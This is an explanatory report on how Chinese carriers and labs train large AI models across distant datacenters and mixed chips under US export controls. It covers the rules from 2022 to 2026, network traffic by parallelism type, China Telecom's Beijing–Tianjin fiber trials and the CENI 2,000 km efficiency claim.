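# Cross-datacenter and mixed-chip AI training in China under export controls

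## The chip restrictions and what it takes to split a training run

Cross-datacenter training means training one AI model in two or more datacenters at the same time. Training usually runs in a single cluster, a set of accelerators on one fast local network, usually in one building or campus. An accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of AI training, such as an Nvidia GPU or a Huawei Ascend. US export rules restrict the accelerators that Chinese telecom carriers, laboratories and companies can buy. Working under these rules, they report having trained large models across sites hundreds or even thousands of kilometers apart. Some also report mixed-chip training, which uses accelerators of different makes or generations in the same run.

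In an early report, Patrick Moorhead, chief analyst at Moor Insights & Strategy, wrote on X on September 27, 2024 that China had been the first to train a single generative model across several data centers. Morales repeated the claim in *China makes AI breakthrough* and added that the run had used different types of GPU. The evidence is thin because Moorhead heard the story in a private conversation around a meeting under a non-disclosure agreement, and named no developer or model. The evidence for mixed GPU types is even weaker. In the part of the post quoted in *China is the first to train a single generative AI model*, Moorhead praised Chinese clusters for coping with "lower-performing hardware" and mentioned the several data centers as a separate point. China was also not the first, since Google had already trained Gemini 1 Ultra across several data centers, according to SemiAnalysis'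 *Multi-Datacenter Training*.

### The US rules, October 2022 to December 2026

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security released *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* on October 7, 2022, and the rule took effect in stages through October 21. It required a license to send an accelerator to China if the chip reached two limits at once.

One limit was 4,800 for processing speed, measured as trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers the chip works on. A chip reaches it with 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers or 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. The other limit was 600 gigabytes per second for data exchanged with other chips, excluding memory, summed over all connections and both directions. The Bureau took each chip's figures from the highest values in the maker's manuals and brochures. Most license applications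 faced a presumption of denial, meaning that officials started from a refusal.

The rule covered only chips that reached both limits, so a maker could avoid it by slowing a chip's links without reducing its computing speed. Nvidia did this with the A800, a version of the A100 with links slowed from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. Chinese buyers could still get a chip that was as fast as the A100 on its own, though somewhat worse when linked to other chips. The same rule also restricted exports for Chinese supercomputers, which it defined partly by whether a given amount of computing power fit within 41,600 cubic feet.

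The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which appeared in the Federal Register on October 25, 2023, closed the A800 route. It dropped the test of link speed. In its place stand two quantities:

- Total processing performance, or TPP, is the old product of operations per second and bit length.
- Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimeters.

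A datacenter accelerator falls under the strictest entry if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density at least 5.92. Without the density test, a designer could have split one powerful chip into several small ones, each under the TPP limit, and packaged them side by side. Nvidia then made the H20 to fit the new limits. It was much slower at arithmetic but kept fast memory and links, which the rule did not limit.

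The Trump administration then halted H20 exports in April 2025 and reversed the decision three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell China the H200, a far stronger chip, and that AMD could sell it the comparable MI325X, in exchange for a 25 percent fee to the US government, according to a legal summary on JD Supra.

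The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the announcement into law on January 15, 2026. Officials now review an application case by case if the chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip reads and writes its own attached memory, so it has nothing to do with links between chips. The ceiling on TPP is more than four times the 4,800 of the earlier rules. The license requirement itself stays, and so do a good many conditions:

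- The chip must already be on sale in the United States, with enough supply there that exports delay no American order.
- Shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half of the volume of that product shipped to US customers.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample of each shipment before export.
- The Chinese recipient must screen its own customers, including those who use the chips remotely.

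The applicant must also report the chip's interconnect bandwidth, but the rule doesn't cap it. Applications for chips above the two performance limits still face a presumption of denial.

Chips with a US export license also need China's approval, which it grants case by case. Jeffrey Kessler, a Commerce Department official, told Congress in July that very few H200s had reached mainland China or Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). The first approved deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, followed in August, but most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). In mid-November, Nvidia's management told analysts that it had stopped shipping Hopper-generation chips, which include the H200, to China after $2.4 billion of licensed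 sales there that quarter (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval*). The company also left Chinese data center revenue out of its forecast (Betz, 2026, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*).

Guidance of May 31, 2026 from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) reminded exporters that, even outside China, they need a license for advanced chips meant for any company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in China. The guidance did not cover renting computing power. The Bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced a rule, in force since November 19, 2026, meant to stop Chinese companies from getting around the controls through datacenters in third countries.

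According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters need a license if they know that the chips will go into a datacenter that provides companies headquartered in China with more than 12,000,000 TPP in aggregate. That is about 570 chips at the January ceiling of 21,000 TPP per chip, or 2,500 at the old limit of 4,800, which is very few by the standards of large training runs. "Linked data centers", meaning sites networked to share resources and balance work as a unified whole, are counted together, so an operator cannot get under the threshold by dividing a facility in two. Operators who already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a license. The rule also extends the chip license requirement to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an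 exclusion for qualifying US-headquartered buyers.

As of December 2026, a Chinese company can get H200-class chips only if the US and Chinese governments both agree and Nvidia chooses to ship. It has little prospect of legally buying anything stronger, and it can rent only modest amounts of computing abroad unless the exporter or operator has a license. These rules leave a Chinese owner free to connect the chips it already holds inside China in any way that engineering allows.

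### What a training step sends over the network

A large model consists of billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, arranged in layers. Training repeats one step many thousands of times. In each step, the chips pass a batch of text forward through the layers to predict each next token (a word or a piece of one) and compare the predictions with the real text. They then work backward through the layers to find which way and how far to change each parameter to reduce the error, and apply these corrections, called gradients. In ordinary training, each step starts from the parameters the previous step changed, so it cannot begin until that step has finished, and a slow link can hold up thousands of chips.

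One chip cannot hold a large model, let alone process the training data in a reasonable time, so engineers divide the work among many chips. An example makes the ways of dividing it easier to compare. The example model has 70 billion parameters in 80 layers, and each layer outputs 8,192 two-byte numbers per token. One training step covers about 4 million tokens, which the chips process in 1,000 pieces of 4,096 tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so 1,000 chips that each sustain 400 trillion operations per second need 4.3 seconds of arithmetic per step. The chips are split between two sites, joined by a link that carries 400 gigabits per second each way.

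In **data parallelism**, each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and works on different data. At the end of each step, the groups average their gradients so the copies stay identical. The reference notes *LLM training* call this the simplest way to train at scale. They place the exchange after each epoch, a full pass through the data, but in standard training it happens at every step. In the example, the gradients total 140 gigabytes and take 2.8 seconds to cross the link. This is a heavy load, but it comes only once per step, and engineers can start sending the gradients of the last layers while the chips are still computing those of the earlier ones.

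**Pipeline parallelism** puts successive layers on different chips. Suppose layers 1 to 40 are at one site and layers 41 to 80 at the other. Only layer 40's output crosses the link, with the corresponding gradients coming back. For one piece of text, that is 67 megabytes in each direction. The whole step requires 67 gigabytes each way, which takes 1.3 seconds of link time, spread evenly over the step. While one piece travels, the receiving site can work on earlier ones. However, some chips sit idle at the start and end of each step, while the pipeline fills and empties, and a longer link increases this idle time.

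**Tensor parallelism** splits the arithmetic of a single layer over several chips. Each chip computes only part of the layer's result, so the chips must combine their parts before the computation can continue. A common design does this twice per layer in the forward pass and twice in the backward pass. With 80 layers, that makes 320 exchanges for each piece of text, and each exchange moves 67 megabytes each way. The total for the step is about 21 terabytes each way, which the link would need seven minutes to carry, while the step's arithmetic takes 4.3 seconds.

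Chip-to-chip links are built to carry this traffic. An accelerator at the October 2022 limit of 600 gigabytes per second, counted over both directions, can exchange as much data as six of the example's long-distance links combined. Engineers therefore usually keep tensor parallelism inside a server or a small group of servers, however they divide the rest of the training run.

### Distance, delay and bandwidth

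Adding fiber increases bandwidth, the number of bits that arrive each second. Ten links carry the 140 gigabytes of gradients in 0.28 seconds. But more fiber does not reduce delay, the time each bit spends on the way. Light in glass travels at about two thirds of its speed in a vacuum, so it takes about 5 microseconds to cover a kilometer. A signal needs 0.5 milliseconds for 100 km, 5 milliseconds for 1,000 km and 10 milliseconds for 2,000 km, and twice as long if the sender has to wait for an answer. Real routes are longer than a straight line, and the equipment along them adds some delay. Inside a cluster, a message typically takes a few microseconds.

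How much a delay slows training depends on how often the chips must stop and wait for it. Data parallelism waits about once per step, and 5 milliseconds hardly matter beside 4.3 seconds. Pipeline parallelism can hide most of the delay by processing other pieces of text in the meantime. Tensor parallelism has to wait at every exchange. Over 1,000 km, 320 exchanges of 5 milliseconds each add up to 1.6 seconds of waiting for one piece of text, even on a link of unlimited bandwidth. A group of eight of the example's chips would finish the arithmetic for that piece in about half a second. So only the lighter traffic, from data or pipeline parallelism, can sensibly cross a long link. Google trained Gemini this way, keeping each copy of the model within one tightly connected block of chips and using data parallelism between blocks and between sites.

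Two-level training cuts the traffic further. Each cluster independently trains its own copy of the model on its own data for many steps, perhaps a hundred. The clusters then combine their changes, start again from the common result, and repeat. Engineers also call this local-update training, or DiLoCo-style training after a method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023. In the example, the 2.8-second exchange would happen once in more than seven minutes instead of once every 4.3 seconds, so a far cheaper link would be enough. However, the result is no longer the same as in ordinary training. The copies drift apart between exchanges, and their average may be a worse model than a single copy trained on the same data. Any loss in quality has to be measured by experiment and depends on how the clusters weigh and combine their changes.

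### How to read an efficiency figure

Reports of split runs usually include a percentage. The most useful one is relative efficiency, which is the split run's throughput, in tokens processed per second, divided by the throughput of the same job on the same number of chips at one site. A relative efficiency of 98 percent means that the distance between sites reduced training speed by 2 percent.

A training run that keeps 98 percent of its single-site speed when split across sites can still be slow. Its speed also depends on utilization, the share of a chip's peak arithmetic rate that the run actually uses. If a job runs at 20 percent utilization on one site, keeping 98 percent of that leaves 19.6 percent. With chips of equal peak speed, a competitor that gets 40 percent on one site and loses a fifth of it to distance is still well ahead at 32 percent.

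Relative efficiency can also mislead, because slower chips make a high percentage easier to reach. In the earlier example, with data parallelism between the sites and no overlap between computing and sending, a step takes 4.3 seconds of arithmetic plus 2.8 seconds of transfer, so relative efficiency is 61 percent. With chips a quarter as fast, the arithmetic takes 17.2 seconds and the transfer still takes 2.8, so relative efficiency rises to 86 percent, even though the system processes only about a third as many tokens per second. A high figure from a small or slow test cluster is therefore weak evidence about a large, fast one, which would need a much higher-bandwidth link to match it.

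Two-level training also needs a comparison between the finished model and one trained in the ordinary way on the same data. With an exchange every hundred steps, the example reaches a relative efficiency above 99 percent, but that figure is based on the number of tokens processed and doesn't measure what the model learned from them.

### Reasons to split a run

Splitting a training run doesn't give the owner more chips, and it always adds some overhead. An owner who could house and power all of the same chips in one hall would generally do so. Owners seem to split runs for three reasons, and export controls are only part of the explanation.

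The chip restrictions largely explain why a Chinese developer may have too few chips at any one site. The United States restricts China's access to both imported chips and the equipment for making them. *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, by the research group Epoch AI, argues that the equipment controls make it more costly for China to produce accelerators at the scale that frontier training needs. Epoch AI found that China's top developers still relied mainly on Nvidia. That may be changing, since James described a market in August 2026 that domestic chips already dominated.

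The sequence of rules also helps explain why a company might own several kinds of chips. One that bought what it legally could at each stage might have A100s from before October 2022, A800s from the year after, H20s from later, and Huawei chips to fill the gaps. According to Morales, the motive for mixed-chip training is to let institutions combine a limited stock of A100s with H20s or Ascend 910Bs, though this has historically caused large losses of efficiency.

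Unlike the chip restrictions, limited power also constrains developers who can buy all the chips they want. SemiAnalysis reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were already carrying out plans to spread large training runs over several campuses, and attributed this to construction times, permits, regulation and electricity supply. A cross-datacenter run in China therefore doesn't prove that the export controls are constraining its developer, since American laboratories also split training runs without being subject to those controls.

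The remaining reason is that the chips are already scattered. Different owners built clusters in different places for their own purposes, and moving the hardware is expensive and disruptive. Export controls make joining these clusters more valuable, although they did not determine where most of them were built. An owner who cannot simply order another ten thousand accelerators for a new site has more to gain from using accelerators that sit half idle in another province.

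## China Telecom's fiber trials between Beijing and Tianjin

China Telecom, one of China's three large state-owned carriers, has an interest in joining scattered clusters because it owns datacenters in many provinces and much of the fiber between them. In two trials near Beijing, it trained a large model on 1,024 GPUs split across an optical link, which was 120 km long in one trial and 500 km in the other. The company reports that splitting the job reduced training speed by less than 5 percent in both trials.

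### Set-up and results

China Telecom ran the 120 km trial over existing standard fiber between the Wuqing and Runze datacenters, using GPT3-175B, a 175-billion-parameter workload named after OpenAI's GPT-3. Relative efficiency was over 95 percent with either pipeline or data parallelism, according to Developing Telecoms' *China Telecom Completes the Industry's First 1024-GPUs Distributed Lossless AI Computing Cluster*. The 500 km trial used an unnamed 177-billion-parameter model and had a relative efficiency of 97 to 99 percent across several ways of exchanging data, according to Developing Telecoms' *China Telecom Completes Pilot Commercial Deployment of LLM Distributed Training*.

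China Telecom reached 500 km by looping fiber between Wuqing, a district of Tianjin, and Yinghai, on the southern edge of Beijing, which are well under 100 km apart. It also used loopbacks to reach 120 km. Looped fiber delays and weakens the signal as much as a straight route of the same length would. The delay is 2.5 milliseconds each way over 500 km and 0.6 milliseconds over 120 km. But a loop between neighboring sites is easier to run than a line across several provinces, where other carriers may own part of the route and repair crews may be far away.

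Neither announcement has a date, but the 120 km set-up probably existed by October 2024. That month, *A congestion control mechanism based on distributed AIDC lossless network*, by two China Telecom engineers and one from Huawei (Ji, Li and Zhu, 2024), described a test with two clusters of 512 GPUs each and an optical link of 25.6 terabits per second (Tbit/s). The engineers gave 120 km as the distance between the clusters, so they either measured along the fiber or used a different pair of sites. By August 2025, China Telecom and Huawei were listing 500 km among their design requirements in a white paper on city-wide computing networks, *算力城域网白皮书（2025版）* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), but the 500 km trial may have come before or after that.

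China Telecom did not name the maker of the GPUs in either trial. Huawei engineers co-wrote the technical papers on the 120 km link, so Huawei's Ascend chips are a reasonable but unconfirmed guess. Ascend chips can do this kind of work. *GeoPipe* (Zhang, 2025) reported an experiment at the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications that ran pipeline parallelism between datacenters on Huawei's Ascend system. The researchers cut the idle time in the pipeline by up to 79 percent by sending data while the chips were computing.

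The company also did not report the run's length, the number of training tokens or a finished model. Its percentages compare throughput, which a few hours of training would have been enough to measure. The lack of a finished model matters less than it would with two-level training, because data and pipeline parallelism do the same arithmetic across two sites as at one. But if the run was short, it is still unclear how often a job lasting months would break down.

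The results also don't show how efficiency falls with distance. Ji and colleagues reported over 90 percent efficiency at 120 km with a 25.6 Tbit/s link, yet efficiency was higher in the 500 km trial, which used a link one eighth as fast. Since a longer path and a slower link can't have helped, the improvement must have come from something else, perhaps better software, more computing per step or slower chips.

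### The 32:1 bandwidth ratio

Chinese network engineers use the term convergence ratio for the bandwidth of the computers divided by the bandwidth of the link they share. In the 500 km trial, the computers had 102.4 Tbit/s and the link had 3.2 Tbit/s, a ratio of 32:1. The computers' bandwidth matches 512 accelerators, half of the trial's total, with network ports of 200 gigabits per second (Gbit/s) each. The link's bandwidth equals four wavelengths of light at 800 Gbit/s each. If all 512 accelerators sent data to the other site at once, each would get 6.25 Gbit/s, about 3 percent of its port speed. The 25.6 Tbit/s link of the 120 km set-up would give a ratio of 4:1 with the same computing bandwidth.

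Training can tolerate a 32:1 ratio because the heavy traffic of tensor parallelism stays within each site. With data parallelism, each site can add up the gradients from its own chips, then send only the total. Nvidia recommends the same method for training across datacenters, and estimates that each GPU needs roughly 1/N as much bandwidth between sites as within one.

In a 2024 report on optical networks, *算力时代全光运力应用研究报告*, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, gave the example of two clusters of 5,000 accelerators, each with a 200 Gbit/s port, that could in principle send 1,000 Tbit/s to each other. In the institute's simulations, keeping traffic inside the datacenters and using only data parallelism between them reduced this to on the order of 100 Tbit/s.

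A rough calculation suggests that the result of the 500 km trial is plausible. At two bytes per parameter, the gradients of a 177-billion-parameter model total 354 gigabytes, which take 0.9 seconds to cross a 3.2 Tbit/s link. If a step covers 4 million tokens and each chip sustains 400 trillion operations per second, as in the previous section's example, the 1,024 chips need about 10 seconds to compute each step. Relative efficiency would be 92 percent even if the chips sat idle during the whole transfer, and 97 percent if two thirds of the transfer overlapped with computation.

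If the chips were a quarter as fast, a step would take over 40 seconds, and relative efficiency would reach 98 percent without any overlap. A reader would need to know the chip type and step time to tell how much of the 97 to 99 percent is due to good engineering.

Pipeline parallelism needs even less bandwidth. For a model with GPT-3's layer width of 12,288 numbers, each step sends 98 gigabytes of outputs across the link each way, which takes a quarter of a second. It is harder to keep chips from idling while they wait for one another. *CrossPipe* (Chen, Kubicek and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by planning the order of work around the link's delay and bandwidth.

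These calculations average the traffic over a whole step, but it comes in bursts because chips that finish computing at about the same moment all start sending together. Zhu and colleagues estimated that a datacenter with 10,000 accelerators can produce a burst of 2,000 Tbit/s. When more data arrives than the link can carry, the network has to store the excess, slow the senders down or drop packets.

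### Lost packets and "lossless" networks

Dropped packets are especially harmful because the chips exchange data by remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which one machine writes straight into another's memory without involving the processor at either end. This makes RDMA fast but poor at coping with errors. According to Zhu and colleagues, losing 0.1 percent of packets halves its throughput.

Many RDMA network cards respond to a missing packet by resending it and everything they sent after it. Distance makes this worse, because the sender has to wait longer for a reply from the other end. Over 500 km the wait is at least 5 milliseconds, and in that time a 200 Gbit/s card sends 125 megabytes. One lost packet of a few kilobytes can therefore force the card to send all of that again. Since the chips work in step, a single delayed transfer can hold them all up.

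China Telecom calls a network lossless if it never drops packets because of congestion. *Framework of Distributed AIDC Network* (Li, Ji and Zhu, 2024) gives this as the first requirement for joining AI datacenters. Training can still lose speed on a lossless network, and bits can still arrive damaged, but optical equipment corrects those bits separately by sending some redundant data.

Datacenters usually prevent packet loss from congestion in two ways. With priority flow control (PFC), a switch whose memory is filling up signals the upstream device to pause a whole class of traffic. With explicit congestion notification (ECN), the switch marks passing packets, and the receiver then signals the sender to slow down. Both depend on quick feedback. Inside a cluster, where a round trip might take 10 microseconds, an 800 Gbit/s port receives only about 1 megabyte before the sender reacts. Over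 500 km, the port receives 500 megabytes in that time, far more than an ordinary switch port can store.

In *Minimizing Buffer Utilization for Lossless Inter-DC Links*, Huang, Xue and colleagues also found PFC unsuitable for long-distance links. Zhu and colleagues want network devices with gigabytes of memory per port and finer control. PFC stops every flow in a class, including flows unrelated to the congestion, so they propose giving each RDMA flow its own queue and slowing only the flows that cause congestion.

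### Three techniques from China Telecom and Huawei

Engineers from the two companies described their own solution, the Long-haul Cross-DC Network (LCN), in *Tsinghua Science and Technology* in July 2026. *Real-World Validation of Long-Haul Cross-Datacenter Network for Large Language Model Training* (Lei, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a test on 1,024 GPUs in two datacenters 120 km apart. The engineers report that LCN limited the loss of performance to 3 percent and did better than their baselines. The baselines were a low bar, since they had no "specialized optimization". The comparison is evidence that the techniques help, but it doesn't show how LCN compares with other systems designed for long links. Lei and colleagues also call their work the first production deployment of cross-datacenter training, although Google had trained Gemini across datacenters before they submitted the paper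 in June 2025.

The first technique is an optimized version of **halving and doubling**, a standard method for adding up gradients. Suppose that each of 1,024 chips holds a full set of gradients and all of them need the total. The standard method works like this:

1. The chips form pairs. Each sends half of its gradients to its partner, keeps the other half, and adds what it receives to the half it kept.
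2. The chips change partners and do the same with what they have left, so each now holds a quarter of the gradients, summed over four chips.
3. After ten such rounds, each chip holds 1/1,024 of the gradients, summed over all 1,024 chips.
4. The chips then go through the pairs in reverse order and swap finished pieces. The amount each one holds doubles every round, and after ten more rounds every chip has the complete total.

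This takes 20 rounds. A ring, in which each chip passes pieces to its neighbor, takes 2,046.

The order in which chips pair up determines how much data crosses the long link. If they pair across the two sites in the first round, when they have the most data to exchange, each of the 512 chips at a site sends half a set of gradients. Each sends the same amount again in the last round of doubling, for a total of 512 full sets in each direction. If the chips first finish all the rounds within their own site, each has only a small fraction of a set left to exchange with the other site, and the total is one full set in each direction. For a 175-billion-parameter model, that is 350 gigabytes instead of 179 terabytes, which a 25.6 Tbit/s link would carry in 0.1 seconds instead of 56. In a real run, each chip holds only a slice of the model and exchanges gradients with a smaller group, so the reduction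 is smaller.

Lei and colleagues say their version controls traffic within the datacenter, which fits the local-first order. *Nine Technologies for Lossless Networking in Distributed Supercomputing Data Centers* (Jason, 2024), a blog post for a network equipment vendor, describes a similar scheme in which each datacenter adds up its own data and a few representative servers then exchange the totals. In a simulation with 1 gigabyte of data over 100 km, this scheme beat the ring method by 5 to 60 percent, with the largest gains in the largest systems.

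LCN's second technique is **traffic control for each server**, which adjusts how fast individual servers send data. It probably builds on the mechanism that Ji and colleagues described for their 120 km test, in which every network device monitors its own queues and memory. When a device at the far end becomes congested, it notifies the device nearest the sending server, reporting which port is affected and how full it is. The near device then calculates how much to slow the traffic and signals the server to slow specific flows.

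The first warning still has to travel the full 120 km in Ji and colleagues' diagram, although they present this as a shorter feedback path. The gain comes in later training steps, because the near device records which flows caused congestion and slows them without waiting for another warning. Training traffic repeats from one step to the next, so a flow that causes congestion once will usually do so again. This should work well while the traffic pattern stays the same, and less well just after a failure has changed it.

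The third technique, the **Fast Flow Pipeline**, forwards critical packets first. Zhu and colleagues describe what seems to be the same idea. Large, fast memory absorbs the burst of gradients, and priority rules let the GPUs' small control messages go ahead of them. If 500 megabytes of gradients are waiting at an 800 Gbit/s port, a control message at the back of the queue waits 5 milliseconds, as long as a round trip over 500 km, and chips that need the message to continue sit idle. With priority, the message leaves almost at once and the gradients arrive only slightly later.

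### Broken fibers and the Xirang platform

None of these techniques helps when the link breaks. China Telecom also tested faults in its 120 km trial and found that the failure of one 800 Gbit/s wavelength can cut computing efficiency by more than 40 percent. If that link had the 25.6 Tbit/s that Ji and colleagues described, one wavelength was only about 3 percent of its capacity. The efficiency loss is much larger than the capacity loss because the whole job waits for the transfers that the failed wavelength was carrying. Fiber breaks longer than 100 milliseconds may slow training badly or stop it.

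Such breaks are common. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology counts more than three cuts a year for every 100 km of city fiber cable, which would mean more than one a month on a 500 km route. A stopped run has to restart from its last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model and its training state. The institute says checkpoints are usually three to four hours apart. An interruption would then waste up to two hours on average, or about 2,000 chip-hours with 1,024 accelerators.

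When a fiber route fails, China Telecom switches to another within 50 milliseconds. It uses a wavelength switched optical network, which redirects the wavelengths of light themselves. According to Jason, such a network saves time by calculating backup routes separately from the switching and by using liquid-crystal optical switches that redirect a wavelength within milliseconds. China Telecom calls the switchover seamless, but a 3.2 Tbit/s link would fail to deliver up to 20 gigabytes in 50 milliseconds, and the servers have to send that data again. The training job continues after a short delay, which hardly matters when each step takes several seconds.

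When a failure does stop the job, China Telecom relies on Xirang, its software platform for managing computing power. In the 500 km trial, Xirang restarted training from checkpoints, coordinated the computing and the network across sites, and automatically divided the model among the chips. China Telecom says Xirang locates a fault within seconds and recovers within minutes, but it has not reported how many real faults occurred during the trial. The company's cloud subsidiary, Tianyi Cloud (2024), also advertises Xirang as a way to combine computing power from different providers and different kinds of chip, but the trial reports contain no evidence of either.

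### From 1,024 GPUs to larger runs

The trials come closest to meeting a real need where clusters are small. Zhu and colleagues estimate that more than 70 percent of China's AI computing centers have a capacity of 100 to 300 petaFLOP per second (one petaFLOP is a thousand trillion operations). A site with 512 chips, each performing 300 trillion operations per second, would have a capacity of about 150 petaFLOP per second. Two such centers with a good fiber link could probably work as one, at least while nothing breaks.

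China Telecom trained its latest large language model on 8,192 Ascend chips in one cluster, eight times as many chips as in the fiber trials, according to QbitAI's *8192张昇腾训出285B大模型！权重开源，32页训练手册全公开* (2026). The company has six clusters with about 10,000 domestic accelerators each, according to IT Home's *中国电信柯瑞文：坚持“国芯训国模”，将适度超前算力建设* (2026), a report on a speech by the company's chairman.

If the work per step stayed the same, two of the 10,000-chip clusters would finish their arithmetic about twenty times sooner than the chips in the 500 km trial, but the gradients would be just as large. Joining the clusters with the same relative efficiency would therefore take a much faster link, of about 62 Tbit/s. One fiber could carry that, since the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology puts a fiber's capacity at 64 Tbit/s, with 80 wavelengths of 800 Gbit/s. However, the academy's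 simulations suggest a greater need, of around 100 Tbit/s for clusters half that size and much larger models.

Newer fiber that carries light mainly through air would help over longer distances. In November 2026, Xinhua's *China completes 1,000-km hollow-core fiber transmission verification* (2026) reported that China Telecom and two equipment makers had sent 64 Tbit/s in each direction over 1,007 km of this fiber in a test. The delay was 3.43 milliseconds, compared with about 5 in glass. The companies did not train a model over the link.

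Bandwidth is the easier part to extrapolate. Traffic bursts grow with the number of chips, and so does the chance that a server, switch or cable fails on a given day. More sites also mean more links that can delay the whole job. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology describes a 2024 project that joined three datacenters in Beijing, about 100 km apart, with a measured loss of under 5 percent, but it does not give the number of chips.

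China Telecom also had the advantage of controlling the whole system. In Li and colleagues' framework, a central controller collects traffic data from the network devices and information from the servers about how the engineers have divided the model, then sets the path of every flow. Ji and colleagues' traffic control even slows down individual servers. A carrier can easily arrange this between its own datacenters. If the idle chips belong to a university, a city government and a rival cloud company, each owner would first have to let an outsider's controller monitor and manage its machines.

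## The 2,000-kilometer test and the claim of 98 percent efficiency

On December 3, 2025, a research network linking 40 Chinese cities passed its official acceptance review in Nanjing and went into service. According to Science and Technology Daily's *我国信息通信领域首个国家重大科技基础设施投运* (2025), computing power pooled over 2,000 km of this network can reach 98 percent of the efficiency of a single datacenter of the same size. China Telecom had reported about the same efficiency over a quarter of the distance.

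The newspaper did not describe the test behind the figure. Liu Yunjie, who directs the network project, is also chief scientist of Purple Mountain Laboratories, a Nanjing institute. In an August 2025 white paper, the institute had reported its own 98 percent result over 2,000 km, using 24 Nvidia H20 chips.

### The December 2025 announcement

The network is the China Environment for Network Innovation (CENI), also called the Future Network Test Facility. The State Council put it on a list of 16 major science projects in 2013, and construction began in earnest in 2020, according to *Future Network Testing Facility Project* (2021), a page on the website of Shenzhen's Hetao zone. CENI now has more than 55,000 km of optical links. Researchers can run 128 separate networks and 4,096 trials on it at the same time.

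In the main demonstration, 72 terabytes of data from a radio telescope in Guizhou reached a university in Hubei in 1.6 hours, according to China Daily's *China innovates network technology, achieving efficient data transmission* (2025). That is an average of 100 Gbit/s. Tom's Hardware's *China's new nation-spanning network eclipses 100 Gbps transferring 72 terabytes across 1,000km* gave the same rate and put the capacity of each of CENI's optical channels at 100 Gbit/s, so the transfer may have filled just one. The link in China Telecom's 500 km trial was 32 times as fast. According to the announcement, the same transfer would take 699 days on the traditional internet, but that assumes a connection of about 9.5 Mbit/s, which is slower than many home connections.

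Liu also said that training a model with around 100 billion parameters takes more than 500,000 iterations, or training steps, and that each takes about 16 seconds on CENI. That comes to 93 days. Without reserved bandwidth, competing traffic on the network makes each iteration over 20 seconds longer, which would add almost four months. The figures are consistent with one another, but Liu did not give the number of chips, their type or the amount of text per iteration, so nobody can tell whether 16 seconds is fast.

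The 98 percent figure soon spread more widely than the details behind it. Gizmodo's *China Launches 34,175-Mile AI Network That Acts Like One Massive Supercomputer* (2025) described a pool in which the country's top computing centers work as a unified system. In October 2026, Liu repeated the figure in *发展中国的“算力高铁”* (2026), an essay arguing that a good network can make up for a shortage of computing power at any one site. He wrote that distant chips could work almost as efficiently as if they were in the same machine room. The laboratory's annual conference opened the same week, but according to Xinhua's *未来网络发展大会* (2026), its three headline results concerned AI agents, satellites and terahertz radio, and none was a larger training run.

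### How a network reserves bandwidth

CENI's designers call it a deterministic network. On the ordinary internet, routers forward packets as best they can and drop some when too many arrive. A deterministic network guarantees a given bandwidth, delay and loss rate before the traffic starts. Gizmodo compared its packets to trains running on a fixed timetable.

The white paper, *AI大模型跨域训练池化调度技术体系白皮书* by Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2025), describes a network with three layers. The bottom layer uses optical channels to carry large amounts of data over long distances. The middle layer divides capacity into fixed time slots, so that one user's traffic cannot spill into another's. In the top layer, switches send individual packets at planned times. A controller chooses the path and reserves the capacity on it before a training job begins.

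At an earlier stage, CENI covered 13 provinces and 13,000 km. Liu claimed then that it lost no packets and that its delay varied by less than 20 microseconds even under full load, according to Bork's *China tests CENI, its new data highway*. The article also mentions delays of under 20 microseconds when controlling a vehicle 500 km away. Light takes 2.5 milliseconds to travel that far in fiber, so this figure must also refer to variation in the delay.

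Lost packets matter more for training than small variations in delay do. Liu's essay cites experiments on traditional networks in which throughput halved once packet loss exceeded 0.5 percent and fell almost to zero above 1 percent. Zhu and colleagues gave an even lower threshold for RDMA.

At the acceptance event, Liu's team showed the effect with two 50 Gbit/s channels between the same two places. Only one channel had reserved bandwidth. It carried about 50 Gbit/s, and the other carried about 42. When the team added 50 Gbit/s of competing traffic, the reserved channel kept its speed, but the other soon fell below 1 Gbit/s. An even split would have left the unreserved channel about 25 Gbit/s, so most of the loss probably came from the senders resending data and slowing down in response to missing packets.

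A carrier that dedicates its own fiber to a training job doesn't have this problem, since no one else is using the link. Reserved bandwidth is useful to those without dedicated fiber, because it lets many users share the same fiber.

### The test on 24 chips

Zhou and colleagues wanted to use China's scattered stock of chips for modest jobs. They expect most companies to adapt an existing model to their own data, which might take a few dozen chips for three days.

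The test network had three clusters, with more than 2,000 km of fiber between any two. Most of the split runs used the clusters labeled Qingyang, in Gansu province, and Hangzhou. These cities are about 1,300 km apart in a straight line. The white paper doesn't specify whether the fiber follows a real route between them or loops back, as China Telecom's did.

The model was an enlarged version of Mixtral 8x7B, an open model from the French company Mistral AI. The laboratory raised the number of layers from 32 to 70, which brought the total to 101 billion parameters. Mixtral is a mixture-of-experts model, so each token passes through only some of the parameters in each layer. The enlarged model uses about 28 billion parameters to process each token.

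The 24 H20s formed one pipeline of six stages, with four chips sharing the work of each stage by tensor parallelism. The run used no data parallelism, so only pipeline traffic crossed the long link.

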